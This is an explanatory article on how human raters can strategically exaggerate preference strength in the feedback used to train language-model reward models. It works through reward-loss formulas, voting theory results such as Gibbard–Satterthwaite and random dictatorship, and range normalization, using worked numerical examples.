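# Strategic exaggeration of preference intensity in human feedback

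## Preference strength and how it enters reward training

Strategic exaggeration of preference intensity means stating a stronger preference than one holds in order to change a collective result. Voting theorists have long known that if a rule gives more weight to people who report caring more, people have a reason to exaggerate. The problem now also arises when companies train language models on human judgments of the models' replies, because some companies ask how much better one reply is than another. Whether an exaggerated answer has any effect depends on how the training calculation uses it.

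### Ordinal answers, cardinal answers and the sum

A rater is anyone whose judgments feed such a result, for example a voter, a contest judge, a paid annotator or a chatbot user who clicks on the better of two replies. Raters who give ordinal feedback report only which option is better. Those who give cardinal feedback also report how much better it is, using a rating out of five, a position on a slider, a label such as "much better" or a sum of money. A rater's preference intensity is how much better one option is than another for that rater.

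Suppose a chatbot has produced two replies to a question about a painkiller. Reply A is short, and reply B adds a warning about alcohol. Three raters find A slightly better. The fourth, who has seen an accident caused by mixing the two, finds B much better. A wins a majority vote, three to one. The utilitarian sum, which adds up all raters' stated utilities for each option, can give a different result. If "slightly better" is worth 1 and "much better" is worth 3, the two replies tie. People who favour the sum like it because a few people with much at stake can outweigh many who hardly mind.

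The 1 and the 3 depend on a choice of scale, because a person's utilities have no natural zero or unit. Suppose someone gives three options 2, 3 and 5. Adding 10 to each number, or multiplying each by 100, produces numbers that describe the same preferences. The order is unchanged, and the step up to the best option is still twice the step below it. His choices, even between gambles over the options, can't show which set of numbers is the true one. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in their zero and unit.

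When scores are summed across raters, the zero point of each rater's scale mostly doesn't matter. A rater who adds 10 to all his scores raises every option's total by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, provided he has scored every option. In training data he usually hasn't, so a generous rater raises the totals of whichever replies he happened to see. Comparisons avoid this problem because they use only the differences between scores. The unit of the scale does matter, because a rater who multiplies his scores by 100 gets a hundred times the weight. Anyone who wants to add scores across people therefore has to choose a convention for converting between raters' units. He can give everyone the same five-point scale and treat all points as equal, rescale each rater's scores so that the rater's worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, or measure preferences in dollars. Each of these is a decision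 about how much each person counts, which measuring a single rater can't settle.

Annotators given the same scale may use it differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, which annotators labeled from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The combined labels cluster near −2 and +2 in the parts handled by the firm Scale AI, but near zero in the multilingual part, which a firm called Translated handled. The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give firmer judgments, though easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference. If the first explanation is right, "better" from Scale AI's annotators and "slightly better" from Translated's may express the same opinion.

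### From judgments to a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to bring such judgments into a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards replies that score well.

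The reward model is usually a language model too. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, explain, developers take off the part that produces text and put in its place a part that outputs a single number r for a given prompt and reply. No rater ever reports that number. Raters choose between pairs of replies, and the developers need a formula that links choices to rewards. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

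P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ converts the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that a rater chooses the first. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. Only differences enter the formula, so the fitted rewards have no natural zero, but they do have a unit, log-odds. If many raters compare the same pair and nothing else constrains the two rewards, the fitted difference is the logarithm of the odds of choosing response A, which is ln 3, or about 1.10, when three in four raters choose it. This difference measures how reliably raters choose A, which need not match how much they care about the choice.

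The standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters want different things, fitting one reward model aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Users interact with the policy, the system's rule for choosing its outputs. Developers tune it to raise the average reward, minus a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour. In the idealized case, the exact solution makes the new probability of a reply proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. So the size of a reward difference matters as well as its sign. If A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's, tuning at β = 1 triples the odds of A against B, and tuning at β = 5 multiplies them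 by 243. Halpern and colleagues note that small errors in the reward can grow large at this stage. A small change in the reward caused by one rater can grow in the same way.

### How a stronger answer gains weight

Preference strength often has no effect on reward training. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only which reply the rater chose and drop how strongly they preferred it. Developers who keep the strength can include it in training in several ways.

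The simplest method is regression on ratings. In the Nvidia paper *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict the helpfulness score, from 0 to 4, that raters gave each individual response. Training minimizes the squared error, (r − score)². If several raters score the same response, the sum of these errors is smallest when r is the mean score. The reward difference between two responses is therefore the difference between their mean ratings, which is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of raters. One rater among n can move a response's fitted score by at most 4/n points, by switching from one end of the scale to the other.

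Meta took another route in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an early family of chat models. Its annotators picked the better of two responses and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The developers put a margin m inside the comparison loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

A stronger preference label sets a larger margin, m, in the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a margin of 3, a reward gap of 1 in the right direction still gives a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.31 under the plain comparison loss, so training continues to widen the gap.

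The margin m doesn't give an emphatic rater much power over a single pair. Each rating pushes the reward gap with a force of σ(m − gap), where "gap" is the current lead of the response the rater chose, and that force can never exceed 1. When the two responses are level, a "negligibly better" rating pushes with 0.5 and a "significantly better" rating with 0.95. One emphatic rater therefore cannot outvote two lukewarm ones, however large the developers make the margin. When raters are evenly split, preference strength decides which response leads. For example, one rating for A with margin 1 and one for B with margin 3 leave B ahead by 1.

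Wang and colleagues moved the strength outside the logarithm:

−m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with m = 1, 2 or 3.

They observe that this is like showing the model the stronger comparisons more often. A "much better" counts as three separate answers. Back to the painkiller, with three raters for A at strength 1 and one for B at strength 3. Write d for r(A) − r(B). The total loss is

3 × log(1 + e^(−d)) + 3 × log(1 + e^d),

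which is symmetrical in d and has its minimum at d = 0. The reward model ends up indifferent between a reply that three people preferred and a reply that one person preferred. In general the fitted difference is the logarithm of total strength for A over total strength for B, so on an isolated pair the multiplied loss picks the same winner as the utilitarian sum of stated differences.

Afsharrad and colleagues also describe a soft-label version, alongside the margin and the multiplier. It converts each label into a probability, for instance 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for successively weaker ones, and fits the reward model to that probability as if it were a share of voters.

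The table below gives the fitted lead of A over B on an isolated pair when three raters still call A "slightly better" and only the strength of the fourth rater's stated preference for B varies. It uses the margins, multipliers and probabilities above. The regression row treats the labels as differences between ratings, so its values are in rating points. The other rows are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

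| Training loss | Fourth rater states 1 | States 2 | States 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison only, strength dropped | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Squared error on ratings | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Margin inside the loss | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| Soft labels | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0 |

Using preference strength can make almost no difference for the fourth rater or a very large one, depending on where it enters the formula. In a real reward model, one network scores all the pairs, so an answer about painkillers can also shift rewards for replies about something else. The table is therefore best read as showing the direction and rough size of each effect.

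Developers choose between these losses on accuracy, and the evidence is mixed. In Nvidia's tests, the multiplied loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which measures how well a model picks the better response, while the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5. Afsharrad and colleagues trained smaller models on Nvidia's data and found that the multiplied loss did better than the margin loss with one base model (0.800 against 0.749) and worse with another (0.757 against 0.802). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta itself dropped the margin because the improvement shrank as the data grew. Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses before training. Where a strength label decides which pairs count as similar, a rater who calls a slight difference a large one can keep in the training set a pair that would otherwise be removed.

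How ratings are processed before training can matter as much as the loss. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three closest together, and averaged and rounded them. They discarded pairs where even those three differed by more than two points. This step would remove our fourth rater's answer because the other three raters agree and his is the outlier. An exaggerated rating can get through if the rater prefers the same response as the others. If the only three ratings are 1, 1 and 3, the average rounds to 2, whereas it would have been 1 if the third rater had honestly answered 1. The filter was meant to reduce noise rather than to counter exaggeration, and it improved the benchmark score. Keeping the widely spread pairs lowered the score by one point, and using all the ratings lowered it by a further 0.4. The 2025 dataset with the two annotation firms kept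 both the seven-point span of labels and the filter.

The newest proposal, from Afsharrad and colleagues, drops the hand-set numbers. They object that no particular margin, multiplier or soft probability is based on a model of how people choose labels. (They call graded labels "ordinal" because the grades have an order but no fixed sizes. This report counts them as cardinal feedback because they carry strength.) Their model learns cut points along the scale of reward differences, so that "slightly better" covers one range and "much better" another. The best version scored highest in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. When they shifted every label by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, against 0.843 with clean labels, because the cut points moved with the labels. The cut points might also adjust if every rater overstated in the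 same way, but they would not correct for overstatement by only some raters, because all raters share one set of cut points.

### When a rater becomes strategic

A rater is strategic when he cares how the resulting model will behave and has at least a rough idea of how his answers become its rewards. The fourth rater only needs to suspect that "much better" counts for more. If he finds B only slightly better but answers "much better" for that reason, he is exaggerating. Under the multiplied loss, his exaggeration changes the predicted preference from three-to-one for A to an even split.

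Many raters will lack the motive or the knowledge to exaggerate strategically. An annotator who works through a queue of comparisons and will never use the model has little reason to care how it turns out, and a user who clicks on a reply may not know that the click is used for training. A strong answer also doesn't prove that a rater is being strategic. The annotators whose labels clustered near −2 and +2 may have learned from their employer to sound sure.

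## Why adding up stated intensities rewards overstatement

The painkiller rater who answered "much better" could only triple his weight, because the labels only went up to 3. The classic argument against adding up intensities starts with a scale that has no upper limit.

Suppose three raters must choose between A and B, and each writes down how strongly he prefers his favourite. The first prefers A by 2, the second prefers A by 1, and the third prefers B by 2. If all three are honest, A wins 3 to 2. To make B win, the third rater writes 4 instead. The first rater answers with 6, and the third can then answer with 8.

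| Latest change | First rater, for A | Second rater, for A | Third rater, for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all honest) | 2 | 1 | 2 | A, 3 to 2 |
| Third rater writes 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | B, 4 to 3 |
| First rater writes 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | A, 7 to 4 |
| Third rater writes 8 | 6 | 1 | 8 | B, 8 to 7 |

The raters never reach a point where they would all stop raising their numbers, because a supporter of the losing option can always put it ahead with a larger one. A rater also can't protect himself by choosing one very large number at the start. The other side's total might still turn out slightly higher, and then a larger number would have won. A larger number never hurts him either, so whatever number he writes, there is a larger one that would be a better choice.

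By the last row of the table, the second rater, who has been honest throughout, supplies 1 of the 15 points. The utilitarian sum here favours whoever stated their intensity last, although its supporters wanted it to favour the side with more at stake.

The same thing happens with more than two options. Let S(x) be the total score that everyone else gives to option x, and let u(x) be one rater's true utility for it. Suppose he multiplies all his scores by k, so that the winner is the option with the highest S(x) + k·u(x). If x wins when he uses k, and y wins when he uses a larger multiplier k′, then

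S(x) + k·u(x) ≥ S(y) + k·u(y), and

S(y) + k′·u(y) ≥ S(x) + k′·u(x).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (k′ − k)(u(y) − u(x)) ≥ 0, so he likes y at least as much as x. Multiplying his scores therefore never gets him a worse result, however many options there are and whatever the others have written. For example, suppose the others' totals are 9 for A, 12 for B and 10 for C, and his true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. If he reports them honestly, B wins with 13. If he multiplies them by 4, A wins with 17. With a large enough multiplier he always gets his favourite, unless somebody else is doing the same.

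It's also hard to say what is false about the inflated scores, because utilities have no natural unit. He misstates something only relative to a convention that all the raters are supposed to share, and nobody can directly check whether he has kept to it. The argument rests on the assumptions that he cares only about which option wins and that writing a bigger number has no downside for him.

### Galton's cranks and Vickrey's strategists

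The statistician Francis Galton raised an early version of the problem in *One Vote, One Value* (1907), a letter to *Nature*. According to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* (1924), Galton had in mind a jury assessing damages and a council or committee deciding how much money to give to some purpose. Each member has his own figure and ought to have as much authority as his colleagues. Galton asked how the group should arrive at a single figure.

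He rejected the average. Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his reason, which was that an average gives voting power "to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Suppose four jurors would award £100, £110, £120 and £130, and a fifth would award £1,000. The average is £292, more than twice what any of the first four thinks right. If the fifth juror had said £2,000, it would have been £492. Galton preferred the middle figure, the median, which is £120 in both cases. (Rules built on the median come up later, among the ways to cap a rater's influence.)

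Galton's crank may sincerely believe his figure of £1,000. Galton objected that averaging gives an absurd opinion more weight than a sensible one, even when the absurd opinion is sincere. He made the same complaint, without mentioning dishonesty, in a 1908 memoir that the blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* quotes at length. There he argued that the further a juror strays from the rest, the more he affects the average, so unwise jurors get more weight than wise ones.

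The same arithmetic gives jurors a reason to misreport. Suppose the fifth juror is sensible and thinks £150 is right. If he writes £150, the jury awards £122. If he can guess what the others will write, he can write £290 instead and bring the average to £150. If the juror who wanted £100 responds by writing zero, the award falls only to £130. Damages can't go below zero but have no upper limit, so in this jury the advantage lies with whoever wants a larger award.

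The case against averages rests partly on the motives of the people who supply the figures. Galton also studied a competition in Plymouth in which visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after the butcher had dressed it. According to the same blog post, the 787 legible guesses had an average of 1,197 pounds and a median of 1,207, and the ox weighed 1,198. The average was closer, though one contest can't settle which of the two is the better estimator. The prizes went to the best guesses, and nobody gained by moving the crowd's figure. A juror who wants the plaintiff to get more money does gain by raising the average.

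William Vickrey's *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* (1960) includes a section on "strategic misrepresentations of preferences", meaning deliberate misreporting. The article begins with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns combining individual rankings into a collective one and does not address strategy. Vickrey placed the section on misrepresentation just before his discussion of welfare functions that use cardinal utility, where he considered how to calibrate different people's utilities, for instance by the smallest differences they can detect. The two subjects are connected because calibration sets the unit in which a rater's preferences count, so a rater who can influence his own calibration can influence his weight.

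### Why strength is useless when there are two options

A formula for combining ratings is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, including by overstating a preference. With two options, neither the sum nor any other formula that uses the strength of preferences is strategyproof, and the proof takes only a few lines.

A strategyproof rule that picks A or B from raters' messages can respond to the direction of a rater's preference but not to its strength, whether the messages are numbers, words or anything else. With everyone else's messages fixed, if all the messages a rater could send lead to the same winner, the strength of his preference makes no difference. Otherwise, at least one message leads to A and at least one leads to B. If he prefers A by 0.1, his honest message must lead to A, because otherwise he would gain by switching to one that does. The same is true if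 he prefers A by 100 or by any amount in between, so the result doesn't depend on how strongly he prefers A.

Letting the rule use randomness doesn't help. Each message then gives A some probability of winning, and anyone who prefers A, even slightly, wants to send the message that makes that probability highest. A strategyproof rule therefore has to give A that highest probability for everyone who prefers A.

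This proof still allows many rules, including majority vote and a requirement that A get two thirds of the votes. It also allows some votes to count more than others if the weights are set in advance. In the painkiller example, the developers could give the fourth rater triple weight because he is a pharmacist, and he would still have no reason to lie about which reply he prefers. But they can't give him triple weight because he says he feels strongly, since raters who feel mildly would then say the same.

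The proof assumes that no message requires its sender to give up more than any other. If a stronger message requires a greater sacrifice, a person who mildly prefers A may no longer want to send the message most favourable to A. Some rules are designed to discourage exaggeration this way, by requiring people to give something up when they answer strongly.

### Three or more options

When a rater ranks three options, the ranking doesn't show how close the middle option is to the other two. He might love A, dislike C, and find B nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. A rule that took this into account could choose better compromises.

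If the rule doesn't involve chance, the same reasoning still shows that a strategyproof rule cannot use information about intensity. With the other raters' messages again held fixed, there is a menu of options that this rater could bring about through his own message. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest rater must get his favourite option on that menu, or he would gain by sending the message that leads to it. To find that option, the rule needs only his ranking, not how strongly he prefers one option to another, although ties between favourites require some further convention.

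So strength drops out, but no good rule based on rankings remains either, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. He studied what he called game forms, which are procedures that turn people's choices of action into an outcome, with no assumption about how much they value the outcomes. The action, or strategy, can be a ranking, a set of ratings or a bid. A strategy is dominant for a person if it serves his goals at least as well as any other strategy would, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that a game form can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, only if one person can dictate the outcome or no more than two outcomes are possible. Majority vote between two options falls under the second case.

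Gibbard's theorem covers cardinal ballots as well as rankings. It implies that for some rater the best ballot depends on what other people send, though not that raters who give scores will put the options in the wrong order. For example, a rater might value A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0 under a rule that adds up scores. He wants to give B a high score if the close race is between B and C, but a low one if it is between A and B. He has to guess which race is close, because he can't work that out from his own opinion of B.

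The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the corresponding result for rankings, which voting theorists now call the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives its conditions. The rule must always name a single winner, there must be at least three options, and raters may hold any preferences. If every option can win and no rater is a dictator, in some situation some rater gains by submitting a false ranking. The condition about preferences matters because strategyproof rules exist when everyone's preferences have a known shape, as when each juror likes an award less the further it is from his ideal figure.

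### What chance can and cannot rescue

In the menu argument, strength of preference didn't affect the outcome because every item on the menu was assumed to be a plain option. If the menu contains lotteries, strength matters again. Suppose a rater can choose either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. If he values A at 10 and C at 0, the toss is worth 5 to him on average, so he should take B if he values it above 5 and the toss if he values it below 5. He has no reason to lie, and his answer reveals something about intensity that a ranking leaves out.

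Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, studied game forms with finitely many options, players and strategies. He called a game form straightforward if it guarantees every player a dominant strategy, whatever that player's utilities. He proved that when players use their dominant strategies, any straightforward game form is equivalent to a random draw among simpler ones. Each of these is either unilateral, meaning only one person can affect the outcome, or duple, meaning the outcome always comes from a fixed pair of options.

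One rule of the kind his theorem allows starts with a coin toss. On heads, a rater drawn at random chooses between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. On tails, the raters hold a majority vote between two options drawn at random. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. Intensity matters only when the drawn rater chooses, and it affects only how he trades his own options against each other. The majority vote counts only which option each rater prefers. Adding up intensities was meant to let one rater's strong preference outweigh another's weak one, and this rule never does that.

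Even this use of strength is ruled out if we also require an option to win for certain whenever it is every rater's favourite. The rule above fails this requirement because, when everyone's favourite is A, the coin can still come up tails and the draw can leave A out. A random draw yields A for certain only if every part of it yields A. That excludes the duple parts, since everyone's favourite might be outside the pair. It also limits the unilateral parts. The person in charge must get his favourite whenever everyone else shares it, and since the others have no influence on that part, he must always get it. The only remaining option is to draw a rater at random, perhaps with unequal chances, and give him his favourite. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship.

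This short derivation relies on Gibbard's theorem, which assumes finite sets of strategies. A five-star scale meets that condition, but a scale on which raters can write any number does not. In an influential unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that the random dictatorship result also holds for cardinal ballots with infinite sets of strategies. In the painkiller example, a random dictatorship that gave each rater an equal chance of being chosen would select A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, however strongly the fourth rater felt about alcohol warnings.

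### Would collecting only rankings solve the problem?

Ordinalists conclude that developers should ask raters only for rankings, and they have a good case. If a deterministic strategyproof rule can never use intensity, then asking raters for it either yields useless information or invites them to exaggerate. The case is strongest with two options, since majority vote is strategyproof and summing intensities is not. In reward training, developers commonly record only which of two replies the rater chose, which already follows this advice, whatever their reasons.

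With three or more options, the theorems support the ordinalist case much less, because raters can manipulate rankings too. The Borda count, a well-known ranking rule, gives each option one point for every option a rater places below it, so with four options the places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose two raters rank four replies A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins with 8 points, ahead of B with 7, C with 3 and D with 0. If the third rater instead submits B, C, D, A, moving his true second choice to the bottom, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7.

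He has used a ranking to do roughly what the exaggerator does with numbers. An honest ranking would put B one point ahead of A, but his false ranking puts B three points ahead. The Borda count adds up these points, so it is a sum of intensities in which the rule, rather than the rater, sets the gap between adjacent ranks.

In *A Theory of Measuring, Electing and Ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2006) object to treating a judge's ranking as if it were his preferences. A ranking is a message, and he may choose it strategically like any other. They also propose a measure of how open a rule is to manipulation. It adds the number of judges who could raise a competitor's final grade by changing their own to the number who could lower it, and takes the highest total that any set of grades can produce. With n judges, the total can't exceed 2n. The arithmetic mean reaches that maximum, and according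 to Balinski and Laraki the Borda count does too, so switching from averaged ratings to Borda points would not reduce manipulability on this measure.

Their measure counts how many people can move a result but not how far each can move it, which is where cardinal ballots differ from ranked ones. With four options, a Borda voter can stretch a one-point lead to at most three points, so he can cancel at most three opponents who each put the rival one point ahead. On an unbounded scale, one rater can cancel a million opponents by writing a large enough number.

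Lying with a ranking is also riskier. The third rater had to know that A was the reply to beat, and he had to place C and D above a reply he liked better. If one of the other two raters also lies and submits A, C, D, B, then A wins again, with 6 points to B's 5. If both do, A and C tie at 6 points each, although all three raters think C is worse than both A and B. A rater who multiplies his scores on an unbounded scale doesn't need to know which reply to beat. He keeps every option in its true order, and as the inequality above showed, he can't end up with a worse result than if he had scored honestly.

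This difference counts against scales without limits more than against cardinal feedback in general, though ordinalists can fairly point to it. In a Borda count over ten replies, a rater can stretch a one-point lead to nine points, but he can stretch it only to three with the labels "slightly better", "better" and "much better", counted as 1, 2 and 3. A short rating scale can therefore leave less room for overstatement than a long ranking, although a rater can overstate on the scale without putting any reply in the wrong order.

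## What normalizing every rater to the same range changes

Raters can't outbid one another for ever on a scale with fixed ends. Range normalization gives everyone the same ends by rescaling each rater's utilities u, so that his worst option gets 0 and his best gets 1:

s(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u).

Suppose a rater values four replies at 10, 7, 4 and 0. His normalized scores are 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. They stay the same if he writes 1,000, 700, 400 and 0, or if he adds 50 to every number, so multiplying his scores, which could only help him on an unlimited scale, now does nothing. (If he likes all the options equally, there is no range to divide by, and he counts as an abstainer.)

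*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) studies the rule that adds up these normalized scores. It applies the rule to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which an observer can work out from someone's choices between gambles. Under relative utilitarianism, everyone's scores span the same range, however much they have at stake. The scores of a rater who finds long replies mildly irritating and those of a rater who fears that a reader will die both run from 0 to 1.

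Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, spell out what a planner has to accept to arrive at this rule. They imagine one who follows unanimous preferences, and they ask how he trades one person's chances against another's. If he moves a little probability from Ben's worst option to Ben's favourite, how much will he move from Ann's favourite to her worst in exchange? They impose three conditions:

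- The rate between Ann and Ben depends only on their own preferences, so nobody gets extra weight for having unusual tastes.
- The rate doesn't change when people revise their opinions only of options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- The planner treats everyone alike.

Together these conditions imply a one-for-one rate, which is relative utilitarianism. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so a panel of four raters would need at least 25 replies. Börgers and Choo claim only that a planner who meets the conditions is a relative utilitarian, not that the conditions are fair.

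### Third options as a yardstick

With two options, range normalization turns the utilitarian sum into a majority vote. Each rater's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, however strong the preference. In the painkiller example, reply A gets 3 points and reply B, with the alcohol warning, gets 1. The strength of the fourth rater's preference no longer affects the result. He also can't gain by lying, because majority vote between two options is strategyproof.

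The result changes if the raters also score a third reply, C, which tells the reader to take a dangerous dose. All four raters think C is terrible. The three who slightly prefer A now have normalized scores of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. The fourth, who is more worried about the missing warning, has 1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C. B now wins with 3.7 points to A's 3.5, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

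This breaks Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens keep most of that condition but let changes in intensity affect the collective ranking. They cite Arrow's own remark that any judgment of how strongly someone prefers one option to another must draw on comparisons with further options. Here the disastrous option, C, gives the raters a common point of comparison. For three of them, the gap between A and B is a tenth of the gap between their favorite and C, and for the fourth it is half.

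Raters can still exaggerate within the shared range. If one of A's three supporters lowers B from 0.9 to 0, B falls to 2.8 points and A wins. The fourth rater can respond by lowering A from 0.5 to 0, but A still has 3 points. Once all four raters have given their rival reply a 0, A has 3 points, B has 1, and nobody can exaggerate further. The group is then back to a majority vote between the two leading replies.

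One rater can therefore still exaggerate the difference between any two options, but only up to 1. That is enough to cancel ten people who honestly rate the same two options 0.1 apart in the opposite direction, unless they exaggerate too.

Very small misstatements can also change the result when opinions are evenly balanced. Börgers and Choo show that the rule isn't continuous with an example in which two people have opposite favourites. If both score a third option at 0.5, all three options tie, but if one scores it at 0.5 + ε and the other at 0.5 − ε/2, it wins for every positive ε.

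### Why middle scores move to the ends

To work out a strategic rater's best ballot, we need to know when his scores change the result. They do so only if two options are close to a tie for first place. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, use a model of large elections by Roger Myerson and Robert Weber. Let p(a,b) measure how likely options a and b are to be nearly tied at the top. A ballot that scores a above b changes the winner from b to a with probability p(a,b) × (s(a) − s(b)), and the rater then gains u(a) − u(b). His expected gain, compared with abstaining, adds this up over all pairs:

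gain = sum over pairs of p(a,b) × (s(a) − s(b)) × (u(a) − u(b)).

Núñez and Laslier leave the formula in pairs. Collecting the terms for each option puts it in a form that shows the best ballot at once:

gain = sum over options of s(a) × g(a), where g(a) = sum over b of p(a,b) × (u(a) − u(b)).

g(a) is the rater's gain from each extra point he gives to a. This gain doesn't depend on how many points he has already given, so he has no reason to stop partway. If g(a) is positive, he raises the score to 1, and if it is negative, he lowers it to 0. A score in between is as good as an extreme one only if g(a) is zero.

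If the rater with utilities 10, 7, 4 and 0 thinks every pair is equally likely to tie, we can set each p to 1, since only their proportions matter. His first option then has g = 3 + 6 + 10 = 19, and the others have 7, −5 and −21. His honest ballot of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 gains 21.9, and his best ballot of 1, 1, 0 and 0 gains 26. With equal tie chances, the rule of thumb is to give 1 to every option above the average utility, here 5.25, and 0 to every option below it.

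The rater's best ballot changes if he expects a particular close race. If a near tie between his first and second options is ten times as likely as any other, he should give 1 to his favourite alone. If the likely race is between his third and fourth, he should give 1 to everything except the worst. Someone who sees only his ballot can't separate his opinion of the replies from his guess about the race, and two raters with identical tastes may send different ballots because they expect different races.

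In these cases he never scores a worse option above a better one, but in other cases he would. Suppose he doesn't know whether the other raters are pharmacists, in which case his first and second choices will nearly tie, or lawyers, in which case his third and fourth will. If each of these near ties is ten times as likely as any other, g is 46, −20, 31 and −57, so his best ballot is 1, 0, 1, 0, which scores his third choice above his second. The Myerson–Weber model excludes this case unless all four expected totals are equal, because it assumes that a leading option is much more likely to tie with any third option than a trailing one is.

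The forum post *Comparing Utilities* (2020) informally derives the same all-or-nothing strategy. It also speculates that if people couldn't misreport their preferences, they would still gain by actually coming to hold all-or-nothing preferences, since relative utilitarianism gives the most influence to people who see every option as wonderful or terrible. The post suggests political outrage and black-and-white thinking as a possible real-life parallel.

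### Large groups and small ones

Approval voting accepts only 0 or 1 for each option and elects the option with the highest total. Núñez and Laslier prove that, for strategic raters in a large electorate, a finer scale doesn't change which results are possible. They call a ballot extremal if it doesn't score all options alike and isn't a mixture of other ballots that the rule allows. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the ballot (2, 1, 0) isn't extremal, because it is the average of (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0).

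Because the gain formula is linear, a rater's gain from (2, 1, 0) is the average of his gains from those two ballots. If (2, 1, 0) is his best choice, the other two must be equally good, and he could choose between them by tossing a coin. When a group of like-minded raters does this, the expected totals don't change. The chances of near ties can also stay the same, so nobody else has a reason to change his ballot.

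Núñez and Laslier conclude that two additive rules are strategically equivalent if their extremal ballots are the same once rescaled to the same units. For every equilibrium under one rule, the other has an equilibrium with the same likely winners. In an equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only his own ballot. Five stars, a slider from 0 to 100 and approval voting all meet this condition on extremal ballots. Dhillon and Mertens had already expected voters to give every option either 0 or 1, "except possibly with very small sets of voters", in a remark that Núñez and Laslier quote.

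The equivalence holds when all raters are strategic and share the same estimate of how likely each near tie is. It doesn't determine which equilibrium a group will reach. Whether approval-style results serve people well is a separate question, discussed with the case for cardinal ratings. The model also assumes that one ballot can't noticeably change the chances of a near tie, which is reasonable with a million voters but much less so with five annotators.

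Smith's *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (2005) looks at small groups that use range voting, in which raters score each option from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. A rater who knows everyone else's ballot never needs a middle score, however small the group. He can give 1 to the best option he can make win and to anything he likes better, and 0 to the rest. A rater who is unsure of the other ballots may need a middle score. In one of Smith's examples, a rater values A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0. He knows that the other ballots give them totals of either 1, 1.1 and 1 or 0, 1.1 and 1.2, but he doesn't know which.

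| His ballot for A, B, C | Winner if the others total 1, 1.1, 1 | Winner if the others total 0, 1.1, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A | C |
| 1, 1, 0 | B | B |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A | B |

The honest ballot in the last row gets him the best available result in both cases. Any score for B between 0.1 and 0.9 would do the same, so in this example he benefits from giving B a moderate score, even if it doesn't exactly match his true preference.

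Smith also simulated a group of three with one known ballot and one completely random one. The strategic rater valued his options at 1, 0.832 and 0. When he scored the middle option 1, the outcome was worth 0.8354 to him on average. Scoring it 0 raised the average to 0.8359, and a nearly honest 0.83 raised it to 0.8436. The best score Smith found was 0.58, which gave an average of 0.8512. The rater therefore gained by understating his second choice somewhat, but scoring it 0 was worse for him than scoring it almost honestly.

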